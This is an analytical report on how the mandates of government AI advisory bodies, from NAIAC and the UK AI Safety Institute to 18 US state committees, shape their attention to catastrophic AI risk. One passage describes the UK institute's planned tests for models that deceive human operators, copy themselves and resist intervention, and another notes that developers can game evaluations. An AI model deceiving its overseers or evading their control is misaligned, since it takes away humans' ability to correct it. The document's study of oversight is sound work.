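# How the mandates of government AI advisory bodies shape their safety recommendations

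## Which bodies advise governments on AI, and what does a mandate contain?

A government AI advisory body is an organisation that a government sets up to inform its decisions about artificial intelligence, usually without the power to make those decisions itself. Some of these bodies bring professors and company executives together a few times a year, while others employ engineers who test AI models. Governments create them to gain a lead over rival countries, increase the use of AI at home, protect against what the technology might do, or some combination of these. The government writes these aims into the body's mandate, which sets out its purpose, its duties, whom it reports to and who appoints its members.

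If mandates shape advice, the official who drafts a body's founding text partly decides its safety recommendations before the first meeting. Otherwise, the members, the year or the government of the day must explain why one body warns of disaster and another hardly mentions it.

### Four kinds of body

A standing advisory committee consists mostly of outside members and gives a government non-binding advice for as long as the government keeps it going. The American example is the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), which advises the president. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards, hosts it. Under NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Charter* (2024), the committee has 9 to 35 unpaid members and meets at least twice a year.

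Legislatures sometimes create a one-off commission or task force to answer a large question by a fixed date, and it dissolves when the work is done. Congress did this in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019, which set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). The commission had 15 members, led by Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google. It had $10 million and 22 months to do its work, according to C4ISRNET's *Is $10 million and 22 months enough to shape the future* (2019). In law it was a federal advisory committee, as NAIAC is, but it differed from NAIAC in how long it lasted and what it had to deliver.

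An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests AI models and researches their risks, usually without power to regulate. Britain announced the first in November 2023. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) lists three functions: evaluating advanced AI systems, doing basic safety research and passing information between companies, governments and the public. The institute would not certify any system as "safe" or decide on releases. Its advice therefore reaches ministers largely as test results and research.

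Scientific panels summarise what researchers already know. The United Nations General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve three-year terms and do not cover military AI. They produce one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". If a report contains no safety recommendations, that is because of the panel's terms of reference and is not evidence of what its members think.

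These kinds of bodies overlap. The British institute, for instance, also housed the secretariat for an international scientific report on advanced AI. That report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, was also meant to make no policy recommendations.

### The parts of a mandate

The NAIAC charter is a convenient one to take apart, because in six pages it has nearly every part that a mandate can have.

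The purpose clause is the sentence or list in a founding document that states what the body is for. NAIAC advises on a federal programme, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative, and the committee's charter repeats the programme's four purposes: American leadership in AI research, world leadership in "trustworthy" AI, a workforce ready for the technology, and coordination of research among civilian agencies, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

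A mandate's list of duties follows its statement of purpose and is longer and often broader. NAIAC has thirteen duties. The first concerns the state of American competitiveness, and the third covers the science of AI "including progress toward artificial general intelligence". Safety first appears in the tenth, which tells the committee to advise on whether the Initiative deals adequately with ethical, legal, safety and security issues. That is a narrower question than whether AI is dangerous, because it concerns a government programme. The security commission's list, which NSCAI (2020) released under a freedom-of-information request, has ten entries. The first is competitiveness, and the sixth is risk, but only the risks of military use. The order of a list has no legal force. Congress did not ask the commission to look at wider dangers, but it did not forbid this either, since the tenth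 entry let the commission take up any other matter relevant to the common defence.

The host department supplies staff, rooms and a channel to ministers. NIST handles NAIAC's administration, and the committee reports to the president and Congress through the Secretary of Commerce. The British institute began in the science department and now, according to the government's page *AI Security Institute*, belongs to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government.

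A mandate also sets who appoints the members. The Secretary of Commerce appoints NAIAC's members and chair, who serve at the secretary's discretion, so one cabinet officer can replace the whole committee without changing its purpose. Congress and the executive branch shared the nominations to the security commission. The UN Secretary-General recommends 40 people for the UN panel, and the General Assembly appoints them.

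Budgets vary widely. NAIAC costs NIST about $750,000 a year, which pays for travel, meetings and contractors, plus the time of two staff. That is too little to test a leading AI model. The security commission's $10 million was intended to last less than two years. The UN panel's secretariat has to work within existing resources, though the General Assembly also invited donations, provided they are made public.

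Deadlines vary just as much. NAIAC must report at least once every three years, and the UN panel every year. The security commission's final report was originally due in October 2020, but according to NSCAI's *Final Report*, the commission delivered an interim report that month and the final one later.

A mandate also determines who sets the agenda. The director of NIST picks a federal official from the agency's staff to call or approve every NAIAC meeting and approve every agenda. Britain's AI Council, a committee of outside experts that began work in 2019, had more freedom. Under its terms of reference, members agreed their own yearly priorities with advice from the civil servants who served as its secretariat, and the relevant departments had to respond to each recommendation at the next meeting. Ireland's AI Advisory Council was to answer specific government requests first and then carry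 out its own workplan, according to a record of the Irish parliament (Oireachtas, 2024). When the government chooses the questions, a body may not address a subject simply because it wasn't asked to.

### Competitiveness, innovation, risk and mixed mandates

Mandates fall into four types according to their purpose clauses. A competitiveness mandate aims to advance a country's standing in AI relative to other countries. For example, NAIAC's clause opens with "Ensuring continued United States leadership", and the AI Council's purpose is "to put the UK at the forefront" of the AI and data revolution. NAIAC's mandate is not only about competitiveness, since its clause also contains the word "trustworthy" and its duties touch on safety and rights. But the clause presents even trustworthy systems as something in which the United States should lead the world.

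An innovation mandate aims to increase AI research, investment or use at home, without reference to rivals. The U.S. Code's *National AI Research Resource Task Force* section, for example, required a 12-member group to study whether the United States should build a national research resource for AI, and to "propose a roadmap" for it. The UK's AI Council shows how similar this type can be to a mandate to compete with rivals. According to the British government's web page for the council, *AI Council*, its work was to "support the growth of AI in the UK" and promote adoption, and one of its main areas of focus was "tackling negative perceptions" of the technology. Those are innovation aims, but the council's terms of reference mention being at the forefront, which suggests competition. Where two texts differ like this, the founding document is the better basis for a classification, though the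 web page may be a fair guide to how officials saw the job.

The stated aim of a risk mandate is to identify, measure or reduce harm from AI, including harm to rights and security. The British institute's mission in 2023 was "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. According to its founding paper, the government also expected safer systems to bring wider adoption and wanted Britain to become a global hub for safety research. It hoped the safety work would lead to these commercial benefits, but the mission itself contains no growth target.

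A mixed mandate combines a risk aim with a competitiveness or innovation aim. The institute's predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, had a mixed mandate. Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* that the taskforce's core functions were safety research and evaluation, finding new uses for AI in the public sector, and strengthening British capabilities in AI. When ministers created the institute in November 2023, they gave it the safety work and kept the other two functions in the science department.

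The UN panel does not fit the scheme well. Its mandate to assess the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of AI sounds mixed, but its stated purpose is scientific understanding, and it has no home country whose AI leadership or adoption it could promote.

A body's name is a poor guide to its mandate. Governments reuse a few words (council, commission, task force, institute) that describe at most a body's form. The words "National Security" in the American commission's name suggest a group that looks for danger, but its stated purpose was to "advance the development of artificial intelligence" for defence and security needs, and it called its final recommendations "a strategy for winning the AI era". Britain has used the word "taskforce" for two different jobs. The 2023 taskforce tested AI models for danger, among other things. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes*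 (2026), the AI Taskforce that the prime minister created in July 2026 is to drive the government's AI strategy and unlock AI's opportunities for "growth, prosperity and public sector transformation", a description that does not mention risk.

### What counts as catastrophic risk

Catastrophic risk means the risk of mass harm from AI, for instance through biological or cyber attacks, or through loss of human control over AI systems. The British institute's founding paper makes the term concrete by describing what the institute planned to test. Tests for misuse would examine whether a model could help a criminal break into computer systems, or help someone with a biological or chemical weapon. Tests for loss of control, where human overseers can no longer constrain what a system does, would look for the ability to deceive human operators, copy itself without help, and adapt when people try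 to intervene. The institute also considered tracking whether people could use AI systems to build even more powerful ones, since that might speed up progress abruptly.

The same paper puts societal impacts, such as biased outputs, loss of privacy and damage to trust in institutions, under a separate heading. A body that studies these harms may well have a risk mandate, but they are not catastrophic risks in the sense used here. A committee can therefore write at length about AI's dangers without discussing mass harm. Some cases are hard to classify, such as large disinformation campaigns, which the institute listed next to weapons.

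Loss of control has always been more disputed than misuse, which needs only a dangerous tool and a malicious person. The British minister conceded in the 2023 foreword that the existence of some risks was "contentious and polarising". Official acceptance of loss of control as a risk has since widened. In February 2025 the government told the UK Parliament that it had to consider risks from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. When the UN panel published its preliminary report in July 2026, Bengio, by then its co-chair, said that science could not rule out AI causing catastrophic harm "either on its own or due to malicious users" (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026).

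### The first safety institutes, as they stood in 2024

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) is the standard early description of the safety institutes, but it is now dated. It surveyed seven jurisdictions in autumn 2024 and treated the institutes of Britain, the United States and Japan as a "first wave" with a common design. The British institute became the AI Security Institute in early 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI) that June, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025).

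| Jurisdiction | Body in 2024 | Main activities | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | AI Safety Institute | Evaluations, research, international coordination | £100 million until 2030 |
| United States | AI Safety Institute | Evaluations, standards | $10 million for 2024/2025 |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute | Evaluations, standards | Unclear |
| European Union | AI Office | Regulation, codes of practice, evaluations | €46.5 million to set up |
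| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre | Research | $37 million to set up, in 2022 |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | Evaluations | C$50 million |
| France | AI Evaluation Center | Research and innovation, evaluations | Unclear |

The first three institutes, in Britain, the United States and Japan, were technical bodies inside government with a clear mandate on the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. Each belonged to a ministry for science, commerce or industry. Araujo and colleagues grouped their work into research, standards and cooperation, with evaluations (tests of what a model can do and how it behaves) at the centre of all three. The institutes were alike partly in what they planned to do. By the time of the study, only Britain had published substantial work on actual evaluations, while the United States had a detailed programme and Japan had announced that its institute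 would do no research and development. The EU's AI Office differed from the three because it also enforces law.

The institutes had no regulatory powers, so they depended on the goodwill of the companies whose models they tested. Anthropic and OpenAI signed testing agreements with the American institute. Some journalists reported that companies had not given the British institute the access it wanted, which the institute denied. Critics were also worried by the institutes' closeness to the companies, and feared that voluntary arrangements would weaken oversight and reduce support for binding rules. The study considered this danger manageable if the institutes were open about their work and left regulation to others.

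Critics also complained that the institutes neglected important concerns. Some, particularly interest groups in the United States, held that attention to safety came at the expense of innovation and the race with China. Researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, objected that developers can game tests of the kind the institutes run, that the tests cover bias and fairness poorly, and that examining a model in isolation reveals little about its effects in a hospital or a school. Both complaints concern the mandate, since a body told to study the most advanced models will leave other things out. This narrow focus was deliberate, and the paper credits it with keeping the institutes small, expert and quick. The paper also suggests that a second wave of institutes might put innovation beside safety, and that France, which was about to host the next international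 AI summit, might begin it, though there was too little information to analyse such a wave.

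## How could a mandate change advice, and how would one tell?

A mandate could change a body's advice by limiting the questions it takes up, guiding who joins it, framing the questions for its members, or making it depend on a host department for staff, money and renewal. Researchers have studied all four effects outside AI, mainly in Scandinavian commissions of inquiry (temporary groups that investigate a policy problem for the government) and in experiments with expert witnesses.

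### Which questions are in scope

Advisers mostly answer the questions a government gives them. In Sweden, the government sets terms of reference that identify the issue a committee of inquiry will investigate, according to the Government of Sweden's *Committees* page. These terms matter a great deal because Swedish ministries are small and rely on outside inquiries to prepare policy. A report to the Scottish Parliament cites a count of 3,010 such inquiries between 1990 and 2016. If the terms omit a subject, the government may legislate without any expert study of it.

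The fullest evidence comes from Norway. Hesstvedt and Christensen (2021), in *Political and administrative control of expert groups*, interviewed 11 academics and 15 civil servants with experience of commissions, and assembled data on 413 commissions from 1990 onwards. Interviewees described politicians using the terms of reference to narrow an inquiry. A health ministry official said of a commission that had to assess whether a policy programme should continue, "it was pretty explicit that we were supposed to propose cuts". Another interviewee thought the terms might have read differently with the Christian People's Party in government.

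In 2025, a dispute over whether a commission's mandate should cover oil investment and climate change nearly brought down the Norwegian government (Forum and Hesstvedt 2025, *Party Representation on Government Advisory Commissions*). The Green Party left the budget talks and agreed to support the budget only after it was promised changes to the mandate. Politicians evidently expect scope to matter, but the episode doesn't show whether they are right.

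### Who joins

A purpose clause also affects who seems qualified. A minister who wants advice on growth will probably look for founders and investors, while one who wants advice on danger will look for security researchers, and both groups will bring their existing opinions.

Norwegian governments choose advisers partly for their political sympathies. Hesstvedt and Christensen counted the academics who had served on several commissions, but only under left-leaning governments or only under centre-right ones. The average commission had 2.55 academics, of whom 0.57, or more than a fifth, fitted this description. The measure is rough, because someone who serves twice within a few years may well do so under the same government by chance.

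Forum and Hesstvedt matched 15,124 members of 1,639 commissions between 1972 and 2023 with lists of election candidates. A quarter of the members had a party affiliation, although only about 5% sat on a commission as politicians. A party was 6.8 percentage points more likely to have a member on a commission when it was in office than when it was in opposition. This advantage was about 10 points for a newly formed cabinet and shrank by nearly 3 points a year. Governments still appointed many opponents, and when a commission included members of just one party, that party was in opposition almost half the time.

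Written rules may also influence who sits on an advisory body. Holst, Christensen and Borgen (2025), in *Gender Representation in Expert Advisory Bodies*, traced more than 1,500 Norwegian commissions over nearly half a century. They found that women's share of seats rose almost to parity in the 2010s, as Norway introduced and gradually tightened gender quotas. Women's careers also changed over those decades, so the quotas may not explain the whole rise, but membership rules are easier to enforce than expectations about members' views.

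Conflict-of-interest rules have gaps. The US Food and Drug Administration has policies against conflicts of interest among the scientists on its drug committees but has paid less attention to patient and consumer representatives, whose organisations may take money from drug companies, according to Kanter and Mankowitz's *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (2026). Courts can also restrict a minister's choice of advisers, though American judges disagree about when. One court stayed Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s appointments to a vaccine policy committee, but on appeal one judge could not tell what authority the order rested on, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*.

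### How the question is framed

Two mandates can cover the same subjects but frame them differently. A government might ask one advisory body how the country can lead in AI while managing its risks, and another how it can prevent harm from AI without losing the benefits. A civil servant interviewed by Hesstvedt and Christensen described the Norwegian finance ministry's approach as "the questions you ask determine the answers you get".

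The cleanest test of this idea comes from criminal justice. For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini, Guarnera and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files, leading some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. The experts scored the offenders on two standard risk-assessment instruments. Those who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher scores. The gap between the two groups' averages reached 0.85 of a standard deviation, which is large by the usual conventions. Because both groups reviewed the same files, the difference came from the experts' belief about whom they were helping.

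A more recent experiment had a weaker result. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, gave 159 psychologists and psychology students a summary of a child abuse case and told each that the defence, the victim's side or the court had retained them. The groups' ratings of the child's credibility did not differ significantly, but participants working for the defence emphasised evidence against the child's statement more than those working for the victim's side did. More than half the participants were students, and the sample was smaller than planned.

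If advisory committees behave similarly, a growth mandate might leave members' opinions about danger unchanged but reduce the space those opinions get in the report. The analogy is loose, because a lawyer in a trial wants a particular answer while a minister may want to learn something, and because committee members discuss their text with colleagues for months. There is little direct evidence from committees. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, which covers 2010 to 2021, notes that the FDA worded voting questions on the same issue in very different ways. It says this might have influenced the votes and leaves the matter for future research.

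### Who pays, staffs and renews the body

In Norway the appointing ministry also chooses a commission's secretariat, which gathers the data and usually does much of the writing. On average, half of the secretaries worked for that ministry. One academic told Hesstvedt and Christensen that the secretariat had rewritten a chapter between meetings, deleting points the members had agreed on and adding new ones. A chair working under the finance ministry said that the secretaries "got furious" when told to follow the chair's instructions. None of the civil servants interviewed could recall a minister interfering with a commission while it was working. Ministers influenced commissions at the start, through the terms of reference and the appointments, and left the rest to officials.

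Control was tightest under the powerful finance ministry and loosest under the culture ministry. Hesstvedt and Christensen suggest that politicians care more about subjects with large budgets and public attention. But they also recognise that a government may have no fixed opinion on a complex, uncertain subject and need its experts to form one, which would favour looser control. This seems relevant to AI. They caution that they measured attempts at control and did not establish whether these changed what commissions recommended. They expect the findings to apply better in northern Europe than in countries with more political bureaucracies, such as the United States.

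A host department can also close a body or not convene it. In October 2018 the US Environmental Protection Agency dismissed its panel on particulate matter, the fine soot that damages lungs and hearts, "without notice by press release", according to the Environmental Protection Network's *Written Comments from 17 Members of the CASAC PM Review Panel* (2019). When the health department began looking for new members of the National Vaccine Advisory Committee in August 2026, the committee had not met since 2024, according to Roll Call's *Kennedy looks for new members for revamped vaccine committee* (2026). Advisers who know of such cases may soften their reports to keep their body open, but the soot panel's members did not. Twenty of them met without the agency in October 2019 and concluded that the existing limits were too lenient, as Common Dreams (2019) reported.

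A government's power to instruct a commission may affect its advice more than funding does. Dahlström, Lundberg and Pronin, in *Conflict-resolvers or tools of electoral struggle?*, found that between 1990 and 2016 Swedish governments issued more directives to commissions while the commissions' resources stayed about the same. Commissions with representatives of all the major parties, once about half of the total, made up about 3% by 2016, according to SNS's *The dramatic decline of parliamentary commissions*.

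### Three rival explanations

A body with a risk mandate may warn of disaster for reasons that have little to do with its mandate.

The government's priorities could shape both the mandate and the advice. A cabinet that worries about AI writes a charter that stresses its risks, appoints people who share its concern and funds the tests they want. The charter then predicts the advice, but it may be only one of several ways the cabinet influences that advice. Rewriting the charter under the same cabinet would change the advice if ministers work mainly through the text, but would change little if they work mainly through appointments, funding and informal conversation.

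The year each committee reported could also explain the difference. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and AI capabilities and public concern both grew sharply afterwards. A committee that reported in 2019 had far less reason to discuss loss of control than one that reported in 2024, whatever their charters required.

The choice of members could also explain the advice, if experts write what they already believe and treat the mandate as a formality. Murrie's experiment counts against the extreme version of this view, because random assignment spread the experts' prior opinions across both sides and the scores still differed. In real life, though, nobody assigns experts at random. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 forensic psychologists which side they would work for in a death penalty case. Support for the death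 penalty averaged 2.04 on a nine-point scale among the 18 who would refuse only the prosecution, and 3.33 among the 140 who would work for either side. Nobody would refuse only the defence, so the sorting went in one direction. A researcher who fears AI might similarly decline a seat on a council set up to promote growth.

This kind of self-selection is partly an effect of the mandate, since its wording discouraged the researcher. Members' views are a rival explanation for the advice only where they differ for reasons other than the mandate, such as whom the minister happens to know.

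### Comparisons that separate the explanations

No single comparison rules out all three rivals, but each holds something different constant.

| Comparison | What stays the same | What may still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Different bodies in the same year | The year | Country, government, members |
| One body before and after a new mandate | Country, host department, often the staff | Year, government |
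| One charter under two governments | The text | Year, members, available evidence |
| One person under two mandates | The person | Year, colleagues, the person's reasons for joining |

The easiest way to look for a mandate's effect on advice is to compare different bodies, because there are many of them. The comparison is most informative when the bodies advise the same government in the same year. If two such bodies have different mandates and give different advice, the year and the government's general outlook probably don't explain the difference, though the bodies' members may.

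A change of mandate at one AI body is more revealing if that body can be compared with a similar one whose mandate did not change. Forum and Hesstvedt made this kind of comparison when they studied each party's presence on commissions in and out of office, using the other parties to see how appointments were changing anyway. If both AI bodies start to write more about catastrophic risk in the same months, the new mandate is probably not the cause. Governments also tend to rewrite mandates soon after taking office, so a new mandate often coincides with a new government. The best cases are therefore those in which a government changes its own text.

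If the government changes but an advisory body's charter does not, the charter's wording cannot explain any difference in the advice. American soot limits show both the value and the difficulty of comparing advice across governments. The Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee (CASAC) advises the EPA on these limits under every administration. Under President Trump, the agency proposed to keep the limits unchanged in its *Review of the National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Particulate Matter* (2020), and later did so. In June 2021, under President Biden, it announced that it would reconsider, according to the legal news service JD Supra. CASAC then advised that the annual limit did not adequately protect public health (E&E News, *EPA panel backs tighter soot standards*), and the agency lowered that limit to 9 micrograms per cubic metre (EPA, 2024).

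The change of president seems the more obvious explanation, but stronger evidence could also be one, since CASAC noted that the evidence linking soot to ill health had kept getting stronger from one scientific assessment to the next. The dismissed panel helps to separate the two because its scientists had already called the limits too lenient in 2019, so the later evidence can't have been necessary for that conclusion. More basically, the agency's decisions are not its committee's advice, and a study that confuses them will measure the government's position twice instead of measuring the advice.

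Comparing one person's recommendations on different bodies comes closest to separating the effect of the mandate from that of the members. If an adviser recommends testing for biological weapons risks on one committee but leaves it out on another in the same year, the adviser's beliefs are unlikely to explain the difference. However, committees write reports together, so members may sign text they would not have chosen themselves.

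### An invented example

As a made-up example, suppose that twelve bodies have each published one report. Six have growth mandates (competitiveness or innovation) and six have risk mandates. Five of the six growth bodies don't mention catastrophic risk, but only one of the six risk bodies leaves it out. A reader would naturally conclude that growth mandates cause bodies to leave out catastrophic risk.

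| Invented bodies silent on catastrophic risk | Growth mandate | Risk mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Reports before 2023 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 1 |
| Reports from 2023 onwards | 0 of 1 | 0 of 5 |
| All reports | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

The pattern disappears once the bodies are split by year, because every body was silent before 2023 and none was afterwards. Growth bodies seemed quieter only because the invented governments had created most of them before people worried much about AI.

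This does not prove that mandates have no effect. Ten of the twelve bodies cannot help distinguish the effect of the mandate from that of the date, because their early dates go with growth mandates and their late dates with risk mandates. Only the other two, the early risk body and the late growth body, can do so. If the early risk body had issued a warning and the late growth body had not, the mandate would have predicted all twelve reports and the conclusion would have been reversed. The real bodies most worth studying are therefore risk bodies from before 2023 and growth bodies from after it, even if they are small or obscure.

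### The attention scale

"Silent" is a crude category, since reports vary in how much attention they give a danger. The attention scale has four steps, and a report's score is the highest step it reaches on catastrophic risk.

- **Absent.** The report does not bring up mass harm from AI. Passages on bias, privacy or jobs do not count.
- **Mentioned.** It names such a harm without explaining it, for example in a list of concerns or a quotation from someone else.
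- **Analysed.** It explains how the harm could come about, how likely it is or what the evidence shows.
- **Recommended on.** It asks a named actor to do something about the harm. "The science ministry should test frontier models for help with biological weapons" qualifies. "Society should remain alert to extreme risks" does not, because nobody in particular has to act.

The scale measures attention to a risk rather than alarm about it, so a report that examines loss of control at length and concludes that it is far-fetched still counts as "analysed". The scale does not measure the quality of advice either, since a single careless recommendation outranks fifty pages of careful analysis. A mandate can also cap the score. The UN panel, for example, cannot score above "analysed" because it is barred from prescribing policy.

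### Why the purpose clause decides the classification

The classification of advisory bodies rests on the purpose clause of each mandate, because it has to come from a text that existed before the advice did. Classifying a body by what it became known for would make the argument circular. If a council counts as a risk body because its reports discuss risk, the finding that risk bodies discuss risk is true by definition and is not evidence about mandates. Ideally, the person who classifies the mandates does so before reading any of the reports.

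When a government amends a mandate, each report should be compared with the version in force during drafting, even if a different version applied at publication. Dates also matter for web pages and speeches, because officials may have worded later ones to match what the body was already doing.

However, a government can influence its advisers in ways the purpose clause doesn't show, such as when a secretary rewrites a chapter or a minister proposes a friend as chair. Even if the clause turns out to predict little, governments might still be steering their advisers in these ways.

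## What do 18 US state committee reports show when counted together?

Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, analysed the 18 US state AI committee reports they found. Working from human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers and how computers affect them, they asked whether state policymakers worry about the same things as researchers. They did not set out to study mandates. But the committees all advised governments in one country, and 17 of the 18 reports came out between 2023 and 2025, so differences in date and national politics matter less here than in most comparisons.

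### Finding and scoring the reports

The researchers made 64 search phrases by combining eight terms for a branch of state government, two for AI and four for a committee. For each of the 50 states, they searched Google for these phrases in turn, checking the top ten results, until they found a committee that the legislature or governor had set up. They left out court committees, which mostly interpret existing rules.

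Of the 31 states found to have committees, 18 had published a report. Brookings' *How different states are approaching AI* gives a similar count for June 2025, with 34 states studying AI, 24 through a dedicated group and 10 through a standing committee. The 18 are therefore the states that had started early and finished a report.

The reports run from 5 to 100 pages. For each one, the researchers scored the discussion of benefits and of risks in nine areas, such as health, education and government services. A subject scored 0 if the committee left it out, 1 if the committee mentioned it in passing, and 2 if the committee gave it its own section or developed it with a definition, several examples or recommendations. To avoid penalising short reports, the researchers also gave a 2 to any subject that had clearly been a key consideration.

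The researchers then matched every risk in the reports to the AI Risk Repository, a database that sorts more than 700 risks from 65 research documents into 24 categories. They counted something only if the committee presented it as a risk, so a warning that personal data might leak qualified but "Data privacy is important" did not. One researcher did the matching and discussed it with the others as needed.

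Any mention counted, however brief. On the attention scale, the count separates "absent" from the three higher steps but cannot distinguish a passing mention from a recommendation.

### What the committees wanted and what they wrote about

The researchers recorded a motive only if the report stated it as the committee's mission or goal. They found responsible governance in 15 reports, economic growth in 11 and better government operations in 10. Arkansas had all three motives, aiming to stay "at the forefront of AI innovation", run state services more efficiently and protect its residents.

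The committees wrote more about benefits than about risks. Each of the 18 reports could score up to 2 points for an area's benefits and 2 for its risks, so the maximum for either was 36. Government services scored 30 for benefits and 21 for risks, and health scored 23 and 17. No committee mentioned any risk in agriculture.

A Wilcoxon signed-rank test gave a p-value below 0.0001. The test compares the two scores for the same state and area and checks whether the differences tend to go in the same direction. Scores from one state may resemble each other, so the researchers also ran regressions that allowed for this. Each extra point multiplied the odds that a score was for benefits rather than risks by about 1.68 (95% confidence interval 1.35 to 2.11).

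Committees that named responsible governance as a goal contributed to the nine-point gap between benefits and risks in government services. Only three reports lacked that goal, and they can account for at most six of the nine points, so at least three points must come from the other committees. The scores measure how much a committee wrote, though, and a committee that devotes a page to chatbots and a paragraph to privacy may still care more about privacy.

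The committees' safety recommendations mostly concerned errors and unfairness in systems already in use. Texas proposed mandatory risk assessments for high-risk AI in public agencies and private companies, and Illinois wanted assessments throughout a system's life. Others recommended human oversight, transparency, data privacy and public education about AI. Many left terms such as "high-risk" undefined or asked for more study. Connecticut wanted a permanent advisory committee. Vermont advised against new AI regulations for now.

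### Weapons, mass harm and loss of control

The state committees covered discrimination about as much as the research literature did and unequal performance much more, but they barely covered the risks closest to catastrophe.

| Risk category | Research documents | State reports | Number of reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 63% | 61% | 11 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 17% | 50% | 9 |
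| Lack of transparency or interpretability | 33% | 50% | 9 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% | 3 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 25% | 11% | 2 |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 33% | 5% | 1 |
| AI pursuing goals in conflict with human ones | 48% | 0% | 0 |

The last column is calculated from the percentages, which the researchers mostly rounded down. For cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, the paper's text gives 13% but its table gives 16%. Two of the 18 reports would be 11% and three would be 16.7%, so the correct count is almost certainly three.

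The count of three may overstate attention to catastrophic risk, because the category covers ordinary hacking as well as biological weapons. Even if the two reports on dangerous capabilities are not among these three, at most five reports discussed anything close to catastrophic risk, so at least 13 of the 18 score "absent" on the attention scale.

The overall difference between the reports and the literature is unlikely to be due to chance (chi-squared test, p = 0.015). The researchers used a lenient threshold to decide which individual categories differed, so a few of the 24 would probably pass it by luck. The finding that none of the reports discuss conflicting goals does not depend on that threshold, since a 48% share would have meant eight or nine reports.

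A more serious problem is that the reports are measured against the repository. It draws on documents written to classify AI risks, and such documents naturally include remote risks. Migineishvili and colleagues acknowledge this asymmetry.

Government documents are a fairer standard. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) covers 684 federal laws, bills, orders and agency documents from January 2020 to January 2026, which an AI model classified using the same 24 categories. Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm came up in 112 documents (16%), and AI pursuing conflicting goals came up in 38 (just under 6%). At those rates, about three of the 18 state reports would mention weapons and mass harm and one would mention conflicting goals. In fact, three mentioned weapons and mass harm and none mentioned conflicting goals.

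By that standard the state committees look ordinary. But many federal documents are bills on a narrow subject, while most of the committees had to survey a whole technology, so one might have expected more from them. Federal drafters also went into some detail on mass harm. Of the 112 documents that addressed it, 48 set out specific governance measures, compared with 10 of the 38 that addressed conflicting goals.

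### What states ask their committees to study

State committees may have left out catastrophic risk because their legislatures asked them about other things. *Legislative Approaches to Artificial Intelligence Advisory Bodies* (Rowell, 2026) reviewed 16 bills and resolutions on AI advisory bodies from the 2025 sessions of 13 states and territories. Most of the proposed bodies would last one to two years, and all would be limited to studying and recommending. Their subjects were generally broad and often included the state's own use of AI.

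A Kansas Health Institute (2026) table published the same month lists each bill's topics. A failed Connecticut bill would have covered only AI's effect on the size and cost of the state's workforce. The Illinois task force, which wrote one of the 18 reports, has a longer list that includes consumer data, schools, civil rights, jobs, cybersecurity and what state agencies should buy. The topics listed for Alaska, Connecticut, Guam, Hawaii, Illinois and Kentucky do not include weapons, mass harm or loss of control.

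Of these texts, only the Illinois list is a mandate behind any of the 18 reports, but together they suggest that the level of government limits what committees are asked before anyone chooses between growth and risk. A state that wants advice on buying chatbots has little reason to ask about bioweapons. States can still ask about such risks, and California did convene a working group specifically on frontier models, but only after the 2023 generative AI report that represents it among the 18.

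The people a committee hears from could also matter. New Jersey's committee drew on 35 outside participants, including 19 from industry, 11 from universities and three from civic groups. Migineishvili and colleagues judged that industry, government and academia had the most influence on most of the committees.

### Growth-led and risk-led committees

Readers cannot use the study to sort the reports by motive and compare them, because it gives totals for each motive without listing the states, and the researchers say they could not rank the motives by importance.

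The 18 reports list 36 motives in total, an average of two each. Responsible governance appears in 15 reports and growth in 11, so at least eight must include both. At most three committees cited growth without responsible governance, and between four and seven cited responsible governance without growth. Most of the committees that cited growth therefore had something close to a mixed mandate.

Even a full list would settle little. No committee discussed AI pursuing conflicting goals, so there is no difference between them on that risk for motive to explain. Only three reports covered weapons and mass harm. The strongest evidence that growth mandates discourage such warnings would be if all three came from the seven committees that did not state a growth motive, but random sorting would produce that result about 4% of the time.

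The motives are also an imperfect substitute for mandates, because the researchers took them from the reports themselves. Responsible governance is a broad category that includes Oregon's committee, whose job was to find definitions of AI terms for use in legislation. Not all fifteen reports with this motive therefore came from committees with a mandate to address risk.

State legislators seem to prefer mandates that combine promoting innovation with protecting the public. A failed Kentucky resolution would have directed a single task force both to foster "innovation and competitiveness" and to ensure trusted AI development. Alaska's pending resolution calls for a plan that encourages innovation "while safeguarding public interests".

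Only Vermont's report, from 2020, predates ChatGPT, so the study cannot show how attention to risk changed over time.

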